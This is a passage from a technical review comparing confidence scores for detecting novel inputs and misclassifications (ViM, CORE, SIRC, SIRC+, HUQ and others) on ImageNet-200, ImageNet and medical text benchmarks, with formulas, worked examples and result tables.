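| ViM | 80.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 65.3 | 50.2 |

On the ResNet-50, ViM is almost ten points worse than MSP. More than eight of those points come from using energy as the primary score, and the residual adds only 1.4. On the DenseNet-121, the residual adds 5.5 points to the gap. GradNorm keeps little of the softmax output's ability to find mistakes, and on the DenseNet-121 it is no better than guessing.

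The ResNet-50 misclassifies about 1,900 of its 10,000 test images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, MSP accepts 52% of these mistakes and ViM accepts 78%, which is about 490 more. But ViM accepts fewer novel images, 36% compared with 41% for MSP, averaged over ten sets. If all wrong answers are equally bad, ViM is better only when the classifier receives more than about 8,700 novel images for every 10,000 ordinary ones.

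Energy alone accepts 70% of the mistakes and 33% of the novel images, so adding the residual to energy made both figures worse at this threshold. GradNorm accepts 88% of the mistakes and 43% of the novel images, both worse than MSP.

The average for novel images hides large differences between the sets. On random noise, ViM accepts 0.3% of the images and energy accepts 29%. But on the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, ViM accepts 57%, while energy accepts 32% and MSP 33%. The residual alone accepts 97% of them, because their residuals tend to be unusually small. ViM adds the residual to its score even when it is uninformative, so these small residuals raise its confidence in the iNaturalist images. The same thing happens with colonoscopy frames, where ViM accepts 45% and energy 14%.

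This failure depends on the network as well as the images. On Google's ResNetV2-101, the residual helps somewhat on iNaturalist, where Wang and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 56% for ViM and 75% for energy. Yang and colleagues found that ViM did worse than energy on a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes (76% against 50%) but better on a Swin transformer (3% against 16%). These two tests set the threshold to accept 95% of all in-distribution images, including misclassified ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM gains less on novel images with small residuals, but on some networks it does much worse than energy.

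There is only indirect evidence on how well NNGuide detects misclassifications. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores, including ViM, GradNorm and NNGuide, on networks trained on four smaller image collections. For each test, it identifies the group of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities, such as MSP, dominated these groups for misclassification detection on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting novel images, NNGuide was often in the leading groups on the convolutional networks, as was ViM on the transformers. These rankings agree with the ImageNet-200 results, but they don't show how far NNGuide trails the softmax scores in detecting misclassifications.

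### CORE adds a different kind of feature score

CORE, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, is also a sum, but its secondary score depends on the predicted class. It uses the remainder z⊥, the part of z at right angles to the predicted class's row of W. For each class, it stores m, the average direction of the remainders of that class's training images. The score for a test image with predicted class ŷ is

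(energy − μ_E)/σ_E + (cos(z⊥, m_ŷ) − μ_R)/σ_R

where μ_E, σ_E, μ_R and σ_R are the means and standard deviations of the two terms on training images. Standardising deals with the choice of units. Energy typically lies between 5 and 30 and a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so in a plain sum energy would outweigh the cosine. Leaving out the standardising step lowered the average AUROC from 84.9% to 82.1%. The boundary is still a straight line, on which a loss of one standard deviation in energy cancels a gain of one standard deviation in the cosine.

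Yang and colleagues tested five networks, two trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and three on ImageNet, each with eight sets of novel images. On ImageNet, the methods that need training data were given about 1% of it. The table shows the novelty-detection AUROC, in percent, for CORE and five of the 16 methods they compared it with.

| Network | MSP | Energy | ViM | GradNorm | NNGuide | CORE |
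|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.9 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 51.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 85.0 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 88.8 | 90.7 |
| Average | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 58.7 | 83.0 | 84.9 |

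CORE had the highest average of all 17 methods, ahead of a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features (83.6%). On the two CIFAR-100 networks, however, the best method was *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2024), which adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score and uses no softmax score. It reached 87.7% and 85.1%. On the three ImageNet networks with 1% of the training data, COMBOOD averaged 76.5%, against 87.2% for CORE. With all of the training data, COMBOOD averaged 85.3% and CORE 87.9%, so much of CORE's advantage over COMBOOD comes from needing less data.

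When the two scores are added, a high value on one can cancel a low value on the other. An image whose energy is three standard deviations below average and whose cosine is two above gets a sum of −1, the same as an image half a standard deviation below average on both. The sum is therefore not the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues describe, in which either kind of anomaly is enough to reject an image. Taking the smaller of the two scores would be much closer to an "or", but when they tried a smooth version of that, its average AUROC was 83.8%, about one point below the sum.

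They attribute CORE's success to its two parts failing independently because they come from perpendicular parts of z. Perpendicular quantities can still vary together, just as taller people tend to be wider, so independence has to be measured. The correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the two parts, given earlier, come from the ResNet-18 tested with photographs of house numbers and the ResNet-50 tested with ImageNet-O. Among in-distribution images alone, the correlation ranged from 0.06 on the Swin transformer to 0.49 on the WideResNet. For comparison, the two factors of NNGuide had a correlation of 0.75 on the ResNet-18.

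The correlations are a poor guide to how much merging helps. The WideResNet gained most, though by the independence argument it should have gained least. CORE beat its better component by 3.6 points on that network, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 points on the other four. A low correlation can also mean that one score is useless, as on the ResNet-18, where the two parts of COMBOOD had a correlation of −0.06 and the Mahalanobis part was no better than guessing.

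All these tests measure how well a score separates in-distribution from novel images, and Yang and colleagues report no test on misclassified images. CORE may be worse than MSP at finding mistakes because it starts from energy, which was about eight points worse than MSP at this on ImageNet-200. Using MSP instead of energy lowers CORE's average AUROC for novelty detection from 84.9% to 82.5%. But the cosine might help to find mistakes because, unlike ViM's residual, it depends on the predicted class. A lion that the network labels "tiger" probably still has the remainder of a lion, which may not match the typical tiger's. This is an untested guess.

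## How does the softmax-retaining rule SIRC work, and what did it achieve?

Adding or multiplying the scores lets a high secondary score make up for low softmax confidence. In 2022, Xia and Bouganis proposed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which largely prevents this. SIRC ranks an input almost exactly as softmax would if its secondary score is ordinary or high, and lower if its secondary score is unusually low. Their 2024 paper added SIRC+, which uses several secondary scores at once.

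### Four assumptions about the two scores

Call the softmax-based score S₁ and the feature-based score S₂, with higher values meaning more acceptable for both. SIRC rests on four assumptions.

1. S₁ is higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified and novel ones.
2. S₁ has a maximum possible value, S₁max.
3. S₂ can't separate correct from misclassified inputs, but it tends to be lower for novel inputs than for in-distribution ones.
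4. S₂ helps to detect novel inputs even when S₁ is already known.

MSP can't exceed 1 and negative entropy can't exceed 0, so both satisfy the second assumption. Energy has no upper bound, so it can't serve as the primary score. This matters little because energy is much worse than MSP at detecting wrong predictions.

An operator can test the first half of the third assumption before deployment, using labelled images from the training distribution. On the ResNet-50, the feature norm and the residual pass, with AUROCs near 50% for detecting misclassified images. The nearest-neighbour distance separates mistakes from correct predictions somewhat better than the assumption allows, which does no harm. On the DenseNet-121, however, the feature norm has an AUROC of 37%. The network's mistakes usually have longer feature vectors than its correct predictions, so a rule that gives higher scores to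 long feature vectors would favour mistakes.

The rest of the third assumption and all of the fourth are guesses about novel inputs that the operator hasn't seen yet. Some of these guesses are wrong, as with the residual on iNaturalist.

### The formula

SIRC computes the combined score as

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first bracket is the shortfall, the gap between the softmax score and its highest possible value. An MSP of 0.95 has a shortfall of 0.05. With entropy as the primary score, S₁max is 0 and the shortfall is the entropy.

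The second bracket is a penalty factor that multiplies the shortfall. When S₂ is far above a, the exponential is close to zero and the factor is close to 1, so the ranking depends almost entirely on S₁. When S₂ equals a, the factor is 2. As S₂ falls below a, the factor grows exponentially, and b controls how fast. The minus sign turns a large penalised shortfall into a low score.

To choose a and b, Xia and Bouganis take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of S₂ over in-distribution images, and set

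a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ

They used the ImageNet-200 training images for this. The recipe needs no novel images or labels. If u = (S₂ − μ)/σ is the standardised secondary score, the number of standard deviations an input lies above the average, the penalty factor is 1 + exp(−(u + 3)).

The table shows the factor for several values of u. The last column gives the lowest MSP that the system accepts if the threshold on C is −0.4.

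| u | Penalty factor | Lowest accepted MSP |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| −2 | 1.37 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| −4 | 3.72 | 0.89 |
| −5 | 8.39 | 0.95 |
| −6 | 21.1 | 0.98 |

A very familiar-looking input gains almost nothing over an average one, because the factor can only fall from 1.05 to 1. At this threshold, that is equivalent to raising MSP by 0.02. Adding the two scores would not limit the gain in this way. The penalty for a low S₂ is mild within the ordinary range of variation. If S₂ follows a normal distribution, about 2% of in-distribution images lie below u = −2 and about one in 740 below u = −3.

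### A worked example

Take three inputs with MSP as the primary score.

| Input | MSP | u | Shortfall | Penalty factor | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.053 |
| Second | 0.99 | −5 | 0.01 | 8.39 | −0.084 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.05 | −0.105 |

MSP alone would rank the second input first. SIRC ranks it second, where it would also rank an input with an MSP of 0.92 and an average secondary score. The second input would fall behind the third only if its u dropped below about −5.3.

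SIRC multiplies the shortfall by the penalty, so the more certain the softmax output is, the more evidence it needs from the secondary score to reject the input. An input with an MSP of 0.9999 ranks below the third input only when u is below about −10. If the MSP is exactly 1, the score is 0 whatever the secondary score is, so SIRC can never reject the input.

### The shape of the boundary

Fixing C at the threshold and solving the formula for S₁ gives the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs:

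S₁ = S₁max + C / (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. With S₁ on the horizontal axis, S₂ on the vertical axis and the threshold of −0.4 from above, the boundary at high S₂ is a nearly vertical line at an MSP of 0.60, as it would be for MSP alone. Around S₂ = a it bends to the right, and as S₂ falls further it approaches an MSP of 1. Xia and Bouganis chose the sigmoid because it fits their four assumptions, but they didn't derive it as the best possible shape.

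The lion and tiger network shows how SIRC differs from ViM. Suppose that its training images have an average residual of 0.2, as before, with a standard deviation of 0.1. SIRC uses the negative residual as S₂, so a residual of 0.25 gives u = −0.5.

| | Lion | Lion with more sky | Lion in shadow (misclassified) | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Residual | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 6 |
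| u | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −58 |
| ViM score | 0.13 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −87 |
| SIRC score | −0.125 | −0.129 | −0.499 | about −10²³ |

The extra sky barely changes the SIRC score, and SIRC still rejects the aeroplane by a very large margin. But it gives the blurred fox the same score as the first lion, because the two images have the same MSP and the same residual. Rejecting the fox would require a different secondary score.

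Scores as large as the aeroplane's can overflow a computer's number format, so in practice the code uses the logarithmic form

C = −log(S₁max − S₁) − log(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

which ranks inputs in the same order. The second term is flat for high S₂ and bends into a straight line for low S₂. Far below a, each further standard deviation cancels out a 2.7-fold reduction of the shortfall.

### What a and b do

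Standardising S₂ removes both problems with the simpler rules. Adding a constant to S₂ shifts μ and a by the same amount, and measuring S₂ in other units changes σ and b to match, so neither affects the ranking. Other transformations can still change the ranking. For instance, squaring the residual would keep the images in the same order by residual but change how many standard deviations separate them, and SIRC's score depends on that number.

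The constants a and b can also be tuned. Lowering a and raising b makes SIRC follow softmax more strictly at first, then depart from it more sharply as u falls. With a = μ − 4σ and b = 2/σ, the penalty factor drops from 2 to 1.14 at u = −3, stays at 8.4 at u = −5, and rises from 21 to 56 at u = −6. Xia and Bouganis illustrate such a setting but report their results with the default. They mention that artificial novel images could help with tuning, though the default doesn't need them.

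### Results on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on the same three kinds of ImageNet-200 network as the simpler rules, again averaging over five training runs. The MobileNetV2 misclassified 21% of the test images, the ResNet-50 19% and the DenseNet-121 17%. SIRC doesn't change the trained network, so all the scores are compared on the same mistakes.

The ten sets of novel images are the ones from the earlier comparison of single scores. Some are less varied than their size suggests. For example, the 12,312 colonoscopy frames come from 30 videos, so many must look nearly alike. The researchers left out several sets that earlier papers had used because they found images from the training classes in them.

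They tried MSP and entropy as primary scores, and the norm, the residual and the nearest-neighbour distance as secondary scores. The table shows the ResNet-50 results in percent. "Accepted" is FPR@95, with the threshold set on correct predictions.

| Score | Misclassified: AUROC | Misclassified: accepted | Novel: AUROC | Novel: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 52.1 | 91.5 | 41.3 |
| SIRC, MSP and norm | 90.3 | 52.7 | 92.0 | 38.4 |
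| SIRC, MSP and residual | 90.4 | 52.1 | 92.9 | 33.6 |
| SIRC, MSP and neighbours | 90.4 | 52.3 | 93.0 | 32.6 |
| Entropy | 90.1 | 54.1 | 92.3 | 36.1 |
| SIRC, entropy and norm | 90.0 | 54.3 | 92.7 | 33.7 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 90.1 | 54.0 | 93.8 | 28.4 |
| SIRC, entropy and neighbours | 90.0 | 54.2 | 93.7 | 28.3 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 32.6 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 78.1 | 92.9 | 35.7 |

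Combining entropy with the residual reduces the share of novel images accepted from 36.1% to 28.4%, and it detects mistakes as well as entropy alone. ViM uses the same residual but accepts more novel images and many more mistakes. None of the six combinations lowered AUROC on mistakes by as much as 0.2 points on any of the three architectures.

Some of the improvement over MSP comes from entropy rather than from SIRC. Combining entropy with the residual lowers the share of novel images accepted by 12.9 points compared with MSP, and entropy alone provides 5.2 of those points. But entropy also accepts more mistakes than MSP, 54% compared with 52%, or about 36 more of the ResNet-50's 1,900. Combining MSP with the residual avoids this increase and still accepts 7.7 points fewer novel images than MSP alone.

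If all wrong answers are equally bad, the combination of entropy and residual beats MSP once there are about 280 novel images for every 10,000 ordinary ones, while ViM needs about 8,700 to beat MSP.

The averages in the 2022 results by Xia and Bouganis are a little higher, at 30.1% for entropy with the residual and 38.2% for entropy alone. Those results cover only nine sets of novel images and leave out the tenth, the satellite images, which softmax handles well.

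### Which novel images account for the gain

The next table breaks down the percentage of novel images that the ResNet-50 accepts. Every column uses entropy as the primary score, and the last column is SIRC+ with all three secondary scores.

| Novel images | Entropy alone | With norm | With residual | With neighbours | SIRC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 59.7 |
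| Caltech objects | 37.2 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 40.1 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 28.0 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 24.9 |
| Textures | 30.8 | 27.4 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 10.9 |
| Satellite images | 16.4 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Colonoscopy frames | 17.6 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Tissue slides | 23.4 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 10.6 |
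| Random noise | 51.6 | 45.8 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 57.0 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 47.8 |
| Average | 36.1 | 33.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The residual's average gain over all ten sets is 7.6 points, but 4.7 of those points come from the random-noise set alone. Over the other nine sets its average gain is 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the nearest-neighbour distance. Most classifiers probably receive few images of pure noise, so the nearest-neighbour distance looks like the better choice on this network, even though the two scores have nearly equal average gains over all ten sets.

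The noise result also varies a lot between training runs. Two standard deviations across the five ResNet-50s are about 20 points for entropy alone on noise, about 15 points on the tissue slides, and 2 to 4 points on the more ordinary photographs.

The best secondary score also depends on the network. On the MobileNetV2, entropy alone accepts 34.6% of the novel images. Adding the residual reduces this only to 33.0%, compared with 30.9% for the norm and 30.1% for the nearest-neighbour distance. On the DenseNet-121, the residual reduces the rate most, from 32.7% to 26.5%, and the norm reduces it least, to 31.2%.

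### Networks trained on all of ImageNet

The 2024 paper repeats the comparison on two ready-made networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Google's ResNetV2-101 and a DenseNet-121. It leaves out the similar ImageNet classes and the Caltech objects because they overlap with the training classes, so eight sets of novel images remain. The table gives the percentage of images accepted.

| Score | ResNetV2-101: misclassified | ResNetV2-101: novel | DenseNet-121: misclassified | DenseNet-121: novel |
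|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.9 | 38.8 | 62.7 | 34.5 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 62.4 | 22.8 | 63.3 | 29.6 |
| Entropy | 69.1 | 38.2 | 66.8 | 28.0 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 68.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| ViM | 86.9 | 22.5 | 88.5 | 44.5 |

Entropy is a poor choice on the ResNetV2-101, where it accepts 7 percentage points more of the mistakes than MSP does and almost as many novel images. MSP with the residual is clearly better, matching ViM on novel images while accepting far fewer mistakes. The residual helps much more here than on ImageNet-200, as expected, since it works well by itself on this network. Xia and Bouganis had only one copy of each of these networks, so they couldn't measure the variation between training runs.

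They also tested a third primary score, the Euclidean length of the probability vector, known as DOCTOR. Its results mostly fell between those of MSP and entropy. On the ImageNet-200 ResNet-50, SIRC with DOCTOR and the residual accepted 51.8% of the mistakes and 30.3% of the novel images, fewer of each than MSP.

All five networks are convolutional, and other researchers did not retest SIRC on newer networks until 2026. According to Xia and Bouganis, Cen and colleagues included SIRC in a 2023 benchmark, where it did well, and adapted it for cases where a few novel examples are available in advance.

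### Where SIRC gains little or nothing

No version of SIRC improves on entropy for the similar ImageNet classes. None of the secondary scores is unusually low on these images, so the penalty factor stays near 1. The small losses in that row are well within the variation of about 3 points between training runs.

SIRC also gains nothing when the secondary score fails for other reasons, but it loses very little. On iNaturalist and the colonoscopy frames, where the residual made ViM worse by 25 points or more, using SIRC to combine the residual with entropy raises the share of images accepted by only about half a point. These images have small residuals, so their u is above average, but that can lower SIRC's penalty factor by only a few percent.

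Because of this caution, SIRC leaves a lot of useful information unused when the secondary score is excellent. The table shows the percentage of images accepted on the ResNet-50 by SIRC and by the secondary scores alone.

| Novel images | Neighbours alone | SIRC, entropy and neighbours | ViM | SIRC, entropy and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 9.2 | 16.9 | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| Tissue slides | 2.9 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 20.4 |
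| Random noise | 1.2 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

The nearest-neighbour distance separates noise from correct predictions almost perfectly, yet SIRC with that distance accepts 17.5% of the noise. The residual is a weaker noise detector on its own, accepting 21%, but it works better inside SIRC. A plausible explanation is that SIRC depends on how many standard deviations an input lies below the mean, rather than on its rank. The residual has no upper limit, so noise can lie very far out. The neighbour distance can't exceed √2 in a ResNet-50, so u may not fall far enough to overrule a confident softmax output.

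SIRC sometimes detects mistakes slightly better than MSP alone, although it was not designed to. On the ResNet-50, MSP combined with the residual has an AUROC of 90.43% for misclassified images, against 90.41% for MSP alone, even though the residual alone is no better than guessing. To find out why, Xia and Bouganis fitted simple linear classifiers to the two scores and found that a small weight on the residual does help on this network. Some correct predictions with a high MSP have very large residuals. These predictions lower the residual's AUROC when it is used alone, but they do not harm the combined score because their high MSP already determines their rank. The effect disappears on the DenseNet-121 and is smaller than the variation between training runs, so they advise choosing a secondary score only for its performance on novel images.

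### SIRC+ uses several secondary scores

The norm, the residual and the neighbour distance fail on different images. SIRC+ therefore gives each secondary score its own penalty factor and multiplies them all together:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · Π_m (1 + exp(−b_m(S_m − a_m)))

Each S_m has its own a_m and b_m, set from that score's mean and standard deviation as before. One very low secondary score is enough to push an input down the ranking, and a high value on another can't cancel the penalty.

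Several moderately low secondary scores also add up. Suppose the rule uses three secondary scores and an input has an MSP of 0.97. If one of its secondary scores is three standard deviations below the mean and the others are average, the input ranks level with one that has an MSP of 0.94 and average secondary scores. If two are three standard deviations below, it ranks level with one that has an MSP of 0.89 and average secondary scores. This is justified only if the second score provides information that the first doesn't, since otherwise the rule counts the same evidence twice. The 2024 paper checked this for one pair, the residual and the neighbour distance. OpenImage-O photographs had larger neighbour distances than ImageNet-200 images with the same residual, so the distance does add information there.

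In the table by type of image, SIRC+ beats entropy alone on nine of the ten sets. On eight of them it also beats the best version with a single secondary score. On the colonoscopy frames, where the residual fails, SIRC+ accepts 15.1%, almost as few as SIRC with only the neighbour distance (14.9%). The main attraction seems to be that the operator doesn't have to know in advance which secondary score will work. The gain also depends less on the noise images. Without them, SIRC+ still accepts 7 points fewer of the novel images than entropy does.

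The next table shows the average results for the three architectures on ImageNet-200, in percent, with entropy as the primary score.

| | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel accepted, entropy | 36.1 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Novel accepted, SIRC+ | 24.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| Misclassified accepted, entropy | 54.1 | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| Misclassified accepted, SIRC+ | 55.0 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
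| Misclassified AUROC, entropy | 90.1 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Misclassified AUROC, SIRC+ | 90.0 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

SIRC+ rejects slightly fewer mistakes than entropy does. Each secondary score adds a little noise to the ranking of in-distribution images, and the noise accumulates as the number of scores grows. On the ResNet-50, SIRC+ accepts about 18 more of the 1,900 mistakes, and on the DenseNet-121 about 35 more of 1,720. It also needs more memory, almost all of it for the neighbour distance, which requires storing 12,500 training vectors with 2,048 entries each, or 25.6 million numbers.

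On some networks, SIRC+ accepts noticeably more mistakes than the primary score alone. On Google's ResNetV2-101, the share of mistakes accepted rises from 61.9% to 64.5% with MSP as the primary score, and from 64.5% to 71.0% with DOCTOR, the largest increase in the paper. SIRC+ still accepts fewer novel images, with the share falling from 37.5% to 18.2%. Xia and Bouganis point out that an operator can measure the increase in accepted mistakes on labelled validation images before deployment and drop a secondary score if it is too high. The improvement on novel images is harder to measure in advance, because nobody has collected those images yet.

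## How is Mahalanobis distance blended with softmax confidence?

The SIRC results above use the norm, the residual and the neighbour distance. Other researchers have combined softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, the covariance-scaled distance from z to the nearest class mean, and have tested most of their rules on text. MSP lies between 0 and 1, while the toy network's distances ran from 1 for the lion to 900 for the aeroplane, so every rule needs some way to make the two comparable.

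### Multiplying the two scores

One of the scores in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the softmax score by the Mahalanobis distance as a coefficient, an idea taken from an earlier system called MORE. The network learns its classes in batches, called tasks, and has a separate final layer for each task. For every test image, it must choose which final layer's answer to use, and it should also recognise images of classes it hasn't learned yet.

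The coefficient must shrink as the distance grows, because multiplying MSP by the distance would favour unfamiliar images. One simple choice is to divide MSP by the distance. The toy lion then scores 0.88, the aeroplane 0.001 and the misclassified lion in striped shadow 0.52/2.8 = 0.19. But if an unusual pose puts a correctly classified lion with an MSP of 0.88 at a distance of 5, it scores 0.18, just below the misclassified one. This is the weakness of products described earlier.

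The table shows the results for their own training method, in percent. "Novelty" is the AUROC for separating classes the network has learned from classes it hasn't been trained on, averaged over the training stages. "Accuracy" is measured on all classes after the last task.

| Setting | Novelty: softmax | Novelty: softmax and distance | Accuracy: softmax | Accuracy: softmax and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
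| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 92.1 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 79.3 | 79.5 | 62.9 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 78.2 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | 77.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 76.6 | 80.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 |

Gupta and colleagues write that combining Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence almost always helps. It improved accuracy in four of the five settings, probably because softmax probabilities are hard to compare between final layers, since each layer's add up to one over its own few classes. Results for novelty detection were mixed, with a loss of almost eight points on CIFAR-10. Combining the distance with energy instead of softmax improved novelty detection in all five settings, by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Gupta and colleagues didn't report how well any of these scores separates correct from misclassified images.

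### HUQ merges ranks

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) replaces each score with its rank to avoid the problem of differing units. Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for text classification. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) restate and modify the rule in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*.

HUQ uses two uncertainty scores, both higher for more doubtful inputs. A = 1 − MSP measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. E, a distance or density score such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The rank R(A, D) is the number of examples in a reference set D with a lower value of A, and R(E, D) is the same count for E. D_ID contains the examples in D whose distance is at most a threshold δ_min. A second threshold, δ_max, marks inputs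 as ambiguous.

| Input | HUQ uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Near the training data and clear (E ≤ δ_min, A ≤ δ_max) | R(A, D_ID) |
| Near the training data but ambiguous (E ≤ δ_min, A > δ_max) | R(A, D) |
| Far from the training data (E > δ_min) | (1 − α) · R(E, D) + α · R(A, D) |

HUQ sets δ_min, δ_max and the weight α using labelled validation data. When the distance is below δ_min, HUQ ranks inputs by softmax confidence alone. SIRC also leaves softmax confidence almost unchanged when the secondary score is typical, but it brings in that score gradually, while HUQ switches abruptly.

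Ranks remove the problem of units and zero points, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. An input farther from the training data than every reference example gets the maximum distance rank, whether it is slightly farther or a hundred times farther. Ranks also stretch small differences where many examples have similar scores. If half the reference examples have an MSP above 0.99, half of the rank scale for A covers MSPs between 0.99 and 1.

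Switching between formulas can also make HUQ rank a less suspicious input as more uncertain. For example, with 1,000 reference examples and α = 0.5, an ambiguous input P near the training data with a softmax rank of 950 has a HUQ uncertainty of 950. Input Q is just beyond δ_min, with a distance rank of 905 and a softmax rank of 960, so its HUQ uncertainty is 0.5 · 905 + 0.5 · 960 = 932.5. HUQ would therefore reject P first, even though Q is more suspicious on both scores.

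Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed this kind of misordering and proposed HUQ-2, which has no thresholds. Write a and e for the two ranks divided by the number N of validation examples. Up to a constant factor, the HUQ-2 uncertainty is

(1 − α) · e² · (1 − a/c) + α · a² · (1 − e/c)

where validation data also determine c, which can be 1, 2 or 3. Squaring makes high ranks count for more, and the brackets reduce the weight of each score as the other one rises. With P's distance rank at 300, c = 3 and α = 0.5, P gets 0.44 and Q gets 0.60, so the order is now right.

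With c = 1, however, P gets 0.32 and Q only 0.06. An input with the highest possible rank on both scores would get exactly 0, the lowest possible uncertainty, because each bracket is then zero. With c = 2 and α = 0.5, an input ranked highest on both scores gets the same uncertainty as an input ranked highest on only one. Tuning may avoid the bad values of c, but the formula allows them.

HUQ-2 is also less cautious than HUQ, because an ordinary amount of distance changes the scores of ordinary inputs. The argument that it reduces to softmax confidence near the training data relies on E being small there, but the formula uses the rank of E, and by construction half of all validation examples have a distance rank above N/2. At c = 1 and α = 0.5, raising e from 0 to 0.5 for an input with a = 0.3 changes its score from 0.045 to 0.11.

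### Abstaining on medical texts

The 2025 study tested both rules on eight medical tasks. The three large ones predict a patient's death from hospital notes, one of 363 diagnoses from outpatient records, and up to 50 diagnosis codes per hospital stay. The outpatient dataset has nine million records from a large European city. The other five tasks detect depression or anxiety in short texts and have 190 to 557 people each. The models were BERT-type transformers fine-tuned to classify text.

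The measure is a rescaled AURC, or a rescaled F1 curve for the diagnosis codes, where 0 means rejecting at random and 1 means a perfect ranking. It covers only the part of the curve where the system rejects at most half of its inputs. The table compares softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, and the two hybrids that combine them.

| Task | Softmax | Distance | HUQ | HUQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
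| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hospital diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Depression, essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Depression, social media | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Anxiety, picture descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Anxiety, comments on Covid | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

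HUQ beats softmax on three tasks, ties on one and falls behind on four. HUQ-2 beats it on four, ties on one and falls behind on three. The gains on the in-hospital death and diagnosis-code tasks are many times larger than the variation between the five training runs, which is about 0.01. On the small mental-health sets, the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 0.28, larger than almost every difference in those rows, so those results are weak evidence about any method.

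Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing at finding mistakes on the ResNet-50. But on two of the three large text tasks it did about as well as softmax confidence, and the hybrid beat both, so the distance must contain some information about mistakes on these tasks that softmax confidence lacks.

HUQ's largest gain, on death in hospital, may have been measured against an incorrect softmax baseline. MSP and entropy always rank inputs identically when there are only two classes, and the study reports the same figures for both on the five mental-health sets. On death in hospital, however, it reports 0.38 for MSP and −0.27 for entropy, which can't both be right for a two-class softmax output.

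On the outpatient records, the distance is slightly worse than random, and both hybrids match softmax to two decimals. The tuning seems to have worked as intended, since a useless distance should get no weight. Similarly, when the system could reject single diagnosis codes instead of whole records, HUQ and HUQ-2 gave the same curve as the plain maximum probability under the settings that performed best on the validation data.

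The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of rule. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a robust version, which estimates each class's covariance from its least scattered examples, raised HUQ to 0.47 on the outpatient records. Rejecting 40% of those records with this combination raised accuracy by 15%. But the study tried six hybrids on every task, and picking the best one after seeing the results overstates the performance an operator would get.

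Monte Carlo dropout, a simpler method, runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. It scored 0.49 on the in-hospital death task, slightly above HUQ-2, but was worse than random on the diagnosis code task.

All of these tests measure how well the scores detect the classifier's mistakes on text like its training data. They include no novel classes on which to test the part of HUQ that handles inputs far from that data.

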